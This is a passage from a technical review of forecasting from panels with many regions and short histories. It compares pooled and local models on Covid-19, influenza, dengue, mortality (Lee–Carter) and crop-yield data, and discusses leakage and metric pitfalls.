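Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, isolated the effect of pooling on Covid-19 forecasts for Cyprus. They trained the same models on Cypriot data alone and on data from up to 46 European countries, then forecast the next seven days in Cyprus. The series length T is at most about 600 days. The models are global, since each forecast takes only the country's own last 14 days of data as input. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for three test periods.

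| Test period | XGBoost, Cyprus only | XGBoost, all countries | Transformer, Cyprus only | Transformer, all countries | Last week's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the largest wave, and the final wave | 27.4 | 24.5 | 32.4 | 24.1 | 35.4 |
| Low activity, no waves | 25.3 | 19.2 | 28.7 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| End of the study period | 25.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 | 21.4 | 24.5 |

Pooling cut the error by 11% to 24% for XGBoost and by 26% to 32% for the Transformer. In the second and third periods, both models beat the average of the last seven days when trained on all countries, but neither did when trained on Cyprus alone. Pooling had a similar effect on the seven-day forecasts in the G7 study.

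The benefit of pooling depended on the length of the input window. With only seven days of past cases, XGBoost trained on Cyprus alone beat the pooled version on three of four error measures. With 14 or 21 days, the pooled version was better on all four. This fits the theory that a global model needs a longer window than a local one. However, Komodromos and colleagues chose the 14-day window after seeing results for the first test period, so the pooled models' advantage in that period is somewhat overstated.

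In that first period, pooling improved XGBoost's forecasts only on days within a wave. Its mean absolute error fell from 688 to 512 cases on those days and rose from 137 to 146 on the others. The Transformer's error fell from 716 to 535 on days within a wave and from 160 to 133 on the others. Pooling also helped both models in the second period, which had no waves, so access to other countries' waves can't fully explain the improvement.

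Choosing countries with case counts similar to Cyprus's did not reliably improve forecasts. Komodromos and colleagues split the other countries by whether their case counts had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with those of Cyprus. XGBoost had a mean absolute error of 352 with the correlated group and 423 with the uncorrelated group. The Transformer did better with the uncorrelated group, at 372 compared with 408, although its results varied widely between runs. A country whose waves came months earlier has a low correlation with Cyprus but can still show how a wave grows and fades.

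### Regions a model has never seen

A new region has no history to train on, so its forecasts must come from a model fitted elsewhere. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, measured how this affects forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States, with N = 10 regions and T of about 1,000 weeks. They tested networks on later dates in the same regions and, separately, on regions left out of training.

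For forecasts one week ahead, PatchTST, an attention network that treats each series separately, had a mean squared error of 0.127 on later dates and 0.166 on unseen regions. Averaged over one to four weeks ahead, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.439 and 0.449. A recurrent network's error rose more, from 0.449 to 0.609.

These comparisons probably understate the difficulty of forecasting for a new region. Jafari and colleagues describe the second test as holding out regions, not dates. If the training regions cover the same weeks, the training data include the same influenza seasons from neighbouring regions, which is the leakage described earlier for random hold-outs. The two tests also cover different weeks, so their errors are not strictly comparable.

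Pretrained forecasters rank differently in the same study than in the 40-panel benchmark. Without further training, earlier versions of Chronos had average errors of 0.68 to 0.76, far above PatchTST's 0.439. Twenty years of weekly data on influenza-like illness from ten regions were evidently enough to train a network from scratch. Training PatchTST on other data before the illness data still lowered its error, to 0.412 with influenza hospital admissions and to 0.422 with Californian road traffic. The closely related hospital data helped most, but the traffic data, which have nothing to do with disease, gave well over half as large an improvement.

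*TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter histories. It forecast weekly dengue cases eight weeks ahead in 15 Malaysian and 22 Mexican states, using only 78 or 104 weeks of data from each country, supplemented by long records from Colombia (N = 33, T = 835) and Nicaragua (N = 18, T = 981).

Their method starts with an ordinary forecast, for example from TiRex, a pretrained forecaster. A second forecast comes from an epidemic model in which rainfall and temperature affect how quickly cases grow, with effects that can change beyond a threshold. A small network then receives three numbers for each region and week ahead: the two forecasts and the absolute difference between them. From these it calculates an adjustment and a gate between 0 and 1, and the final forecast is

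ordinary forecast + γ × gate × adjustment + β

The network has about 5,000 parameters, all learned from Colombia and Nicaragua. Only the scale γ and the shift β come from the new country, and all its regions share them, so the number of regions can differ between countries.

| Mean absolute error, cases | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
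| Epidemic model alone | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| Recurrent network, trained on the new country | 34.7 | 43.8 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| TiRex | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with the correction | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

The correction reduced TiRex's error by 7% on average. Even without it, TiRex beat every network trained on the new country's data, so pretraining contributed more than the correction.

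Removing parts of the method shows where the 7% came from. With 104 weeks of data, training the correction on the new country alone instead of on Colombia and Nicaragua raised the error by 5% in Malaysia but made almost no difference in Mexico. Removing the epidemic model's forecast raised the error by 7.5% in Malaysia and 11.5% in Mexico. In Malaysia, the correction without the epidemic model was worse than no correction (27.4 against 26.6).

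The epidemic model was useless on its own in Malaysia but still improved the combined forecast. The gate was closer to fully closed in the Malaysian states where the epidemic model was less accurate, which helps to explain this result. The gate showed no such pattern across Mexican states.

Shukla and colleagues found no meaningful difference between giving each state its own scale and shift and sharing them across states, because they had only 25 or 51 overlapping windows to estimate these values.

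### Mortality: one trend for every age

Demographers have long dealt with wide, short panels by using a latent factor. The standard model, which Lee and Carter proposed in 1992, describes death rates in one country:

log of the death rate at age x in year t = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

Here a(x) is the average log death rate at age x, k(t) is an index of mortality in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the log death rate at age x responds to that index. In this report's terms, k is a latent factor and b(x) is a loading, with ages in place of regions. If the index falls by 1.5 a year and b is 0.012 at age 60, the death rate at 60 falls by about 1.8% a year.

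To fit the model, the forecaster subtracts each age's average and takes the first principal component of what remains. The equation alone does not determine a unique solution, because doubling b and halving k would leave every fitted value unchanged. By convention, the values of b therefore add up to 1 and those of k to 0. The usual forecast for k is a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + γ + new shock

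The estimated drift γ is the average annual change in k, which is the last value minus the first, divided by T − 1. As with the carry-over of a regional factor, data on more ages do little to make the drift more certain.

In *Mortality rate forecasting*, Petneházi and Gáll (2019) compared this model with a small recurrent network of about 330 weights. The data cover 35 countries, with 111 ages each. The paper does not list T, which differs between countries. Petneházi and Gáll forecast the last ten years for each country.

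| Model | Trained on | Root mean squared error | Symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | One country | 0.0115 | 24.9% |
| Lee–Carter with three factors | One country | 0.0078 | 17.3% |
| Recurrent network | One country | 0.0076 | 18.0% |
| Recurrent network | All 35 countries | 0.0058 | 15.8% |
| Recurrent network | All countries, with separate data for men and women added | 0.0055 | 20.8% |

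Pooling data across countries reduced the network's root mean squared error by 24% and improved the forecasts for 28 of the 35 countries. The network's flexibility mattered less, because a network trained on one country was about as accurate as a Lee–Carter model with three factors instead of one.

Adding separate rates for men and women tripled the data, but the percentage error rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Percentage error can disagree with squared error because the oldest ages, where death rates are far higher, dominate the squared error, while the percentage error gives children equal weight.

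Two features of the test favour the pooled network. First, Petneházi and Gáll chose its settings by trial and intuition. Second, the final ten years end at different dates in different countries, so the network could train on one country's data from years it had to forecast in another. Mortality trends in different countries are related, so this is a form of leakage, although its effect may be small.

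*Calibrating the Lee-Carter and the Poisson Lee-Carter models via Neural Networks* (Scognamiglio, 2021) shares data across countries while keeping the Lee–Carter equation. Each population has its own a, b and k, but a single network estimates them all from every population's data. The network includes learned vectors for categories such as country and sex, and layers that combine rates at neighbouring ages. The forecaster then extends each k with the usual random walk, which also provides a range of uncertainty.

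Small countries have the most to gain from pooling because their death rates are noisy. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts, an age group with 25 expected deaths a year has random variation of about 20%, and one with 2,500 has about 2%. Scognamiglio tested joint fitting on all the countries in the Human Mortality Database and found that it gave smoother estimates, especially for small populations, and significantly better forecasts than fitting each country separately.

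Earlier models that shared information, by giving every population either a common trend or a common pattern of response by age, were less successful on large collections of countries. Scognamiglio notes that these restrictions suited similar populations, but that separate Lee–Carter models remained hard to beat on many varied ones. Full pooling had the same weakness in the house-price panel. Both neural studies predate today's pretrained forecasters, which could change the ranking of methods.

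### Crop yields in 12,000 regions

*Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) forecasts maize yields in 36 countries and wheat yields in 27. The data cover 8,211 maize regions and 3,878 wheat regions, an average of 228 and 144 per country. The paper does not list T for each country, but it cannot be more than a few decades because yields are annual and the inputs include satellite measures of vegetation. This study has the highest ratio of regions to dates of all the applied studies here.

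They compared five kinds of model:

- **Statistical baselines** forecast each region's average yield or extend its recent trend.
- **A crop simulation**, LPJmL, calculates daily plant growth from weather, soil and carbon dioxide. Its output is then adjusted to each region's past average and variance.
- **Feature-based machine learning**, such as random forests and XGBoost, uses monthly summaries of weather, soil moisture and vegetation.
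- **Pretrained tabular models** use the same summaries but have already trained on many unrelated tables of data.
- **Deep sequence models**, including recurrent networks and Transformers, read the daily records directly.

The last five years in each country form a walk-forward test with an expanding training window. Settings are chosen using the two years before the test period and then stay fixed.

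The best of 16 data-driven models beat the best of three alternatives (the baselines and the simulation) in 26 of 36 countries for maize (72%) and 21 of 27 for wheat (78%). The median reduction in root mean squared error was 8.8% for maize (95% interval 2.3% to 12.4%) and 11.9% for wheat (4.6% to 13.8%). Both the model and the alternative were chosen in each country after the results were known, so a forecaster who had to choose a model beforehand would probably gain less.

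The gains do not measure the benefit of pooling, because the data-driven models both pool regions within a country and use weather and vegetation data, while the baselines use only each region's own history. Fitting a weather-based model to each region separately would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra inputs, but Kallenberg and colleagues did not do this. They also did not train any model across countries.

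### Good at places, poor at years

Overall accuracy can hide a model's inability to predict good and bad years. Suppose differences between regions account for 80% of the variance in yields and changes from year to year account for the other 20%. A model that forecasts the correct long-run average for every region then explains 80% of the variance, even though it forecasts the same yield for a region in a drought year as in any other.

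Kallenberg and colleagues therefore report three correlations between forecasts and outcomes as well as the overall error. They calculate the spatial correlation across regions within one year, and the temporal correlation across the five test years within one region. For the anomaly correlation, they subtract each region's average observed yield from both the forecasts and the outcomes, then combine all regions and years. For each kind of model, the table includes the one with the lowest median error and gives its medians across countries.

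| Crop and model | Error, % of average yield | Spatial | Temporal | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maize** | | | | |
| Trend | 25.4 | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Crop simulation | 34.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 24.8 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pretrained tabular (TabICL) | 24.2 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Deep sequence (Transformer) | 23.0 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| **Wheat** | | | | |
| Trend | 18.3 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
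| Crop simulation | 23.5 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | 16.7 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Pretrained tabular (TabDPT) | 15.9 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Deep sequence (time-series Transformer) | 19.5 | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

All the models were much better at ranking regions than at ranking years. Even the highest anomaly score, 0.18, corresponds to only about 3% of the variance in yields around each region's average. This would be expected if regions share weather shocks, because data from hundreds of regions can show lasting differences in soil and farming but include only a few national droughts.

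The trend model's negative scores are partly an arithmetic effect. Suppose a region's yields vary randomly around a constant average, and the forecast is the average of all past yields. An unusually large harvest in the first test year raises the forecasts for the next four years, when yields are likely to be lower than in the first. Over five test years, this effect alone produces a correlation of roughly −0.5. The improvement from −0.46 to 0.27 for wheat therefore overstates how much XGBoost learned about the weather.

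The anomaly score has the opposite problem, because errors unrelated to timing can lower it. It subtracts the region's observed average from the forecasts, rather than the forecasts' own average. A model that is one tonne too high in some regions every year will get a lower anomaly score even if it ranks the years perfectly.

With only five test years, a single drought can also dominate the temporal score for every region in a country. But the evidence comes from many countries, whose droughts often fall in different years, so a single drought weakens it less.

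Deep sequence models had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. For maize, the Transformer had the lowest median error, but its improvement over the trend model was not statistically significant, whereas the pretrained TabICL's was. For wheat, the best deep sequence model had a higher median error than the trend model, and both had anomaly scores close to zero. Kallenberg and colleagues suggest that, with so little data in many countries, monthly summaries chosen by experts are a better guide than patterns a network must find in daily records.

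The crop simulation had the best temporal and anomaly scores for wheat, despite its large overall error. It takes its response to weather from plant biology and uses the panel only to adjust each region's average and variance, so it needs few examples of past droughts. The epidemic model in the dengue study contributed in a similar way. But for maize, the random forest and TabICL predicted variation between years better than the simulation did, and all three data-driven models in the table predicted differences between regions much better.

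The main results use weather and satellite data from the whole growing season, so they are estimates at harvest time. Halfway through the season, the median increase in error was only 0.4 percentage points for TabICL on maize and 1.5 for TabDPT on wheat. Kallenberg and colleagues conclude that useful forecasts are possible by then. But the temporal scores of these two models were typically 0.12 to 0.13 lower at mid-season, a large drop from end-of-season medians of 0.33 and 0.22. The overall error barely changes because it depends mostly on differences between regions, which the models can already estimate before planting.
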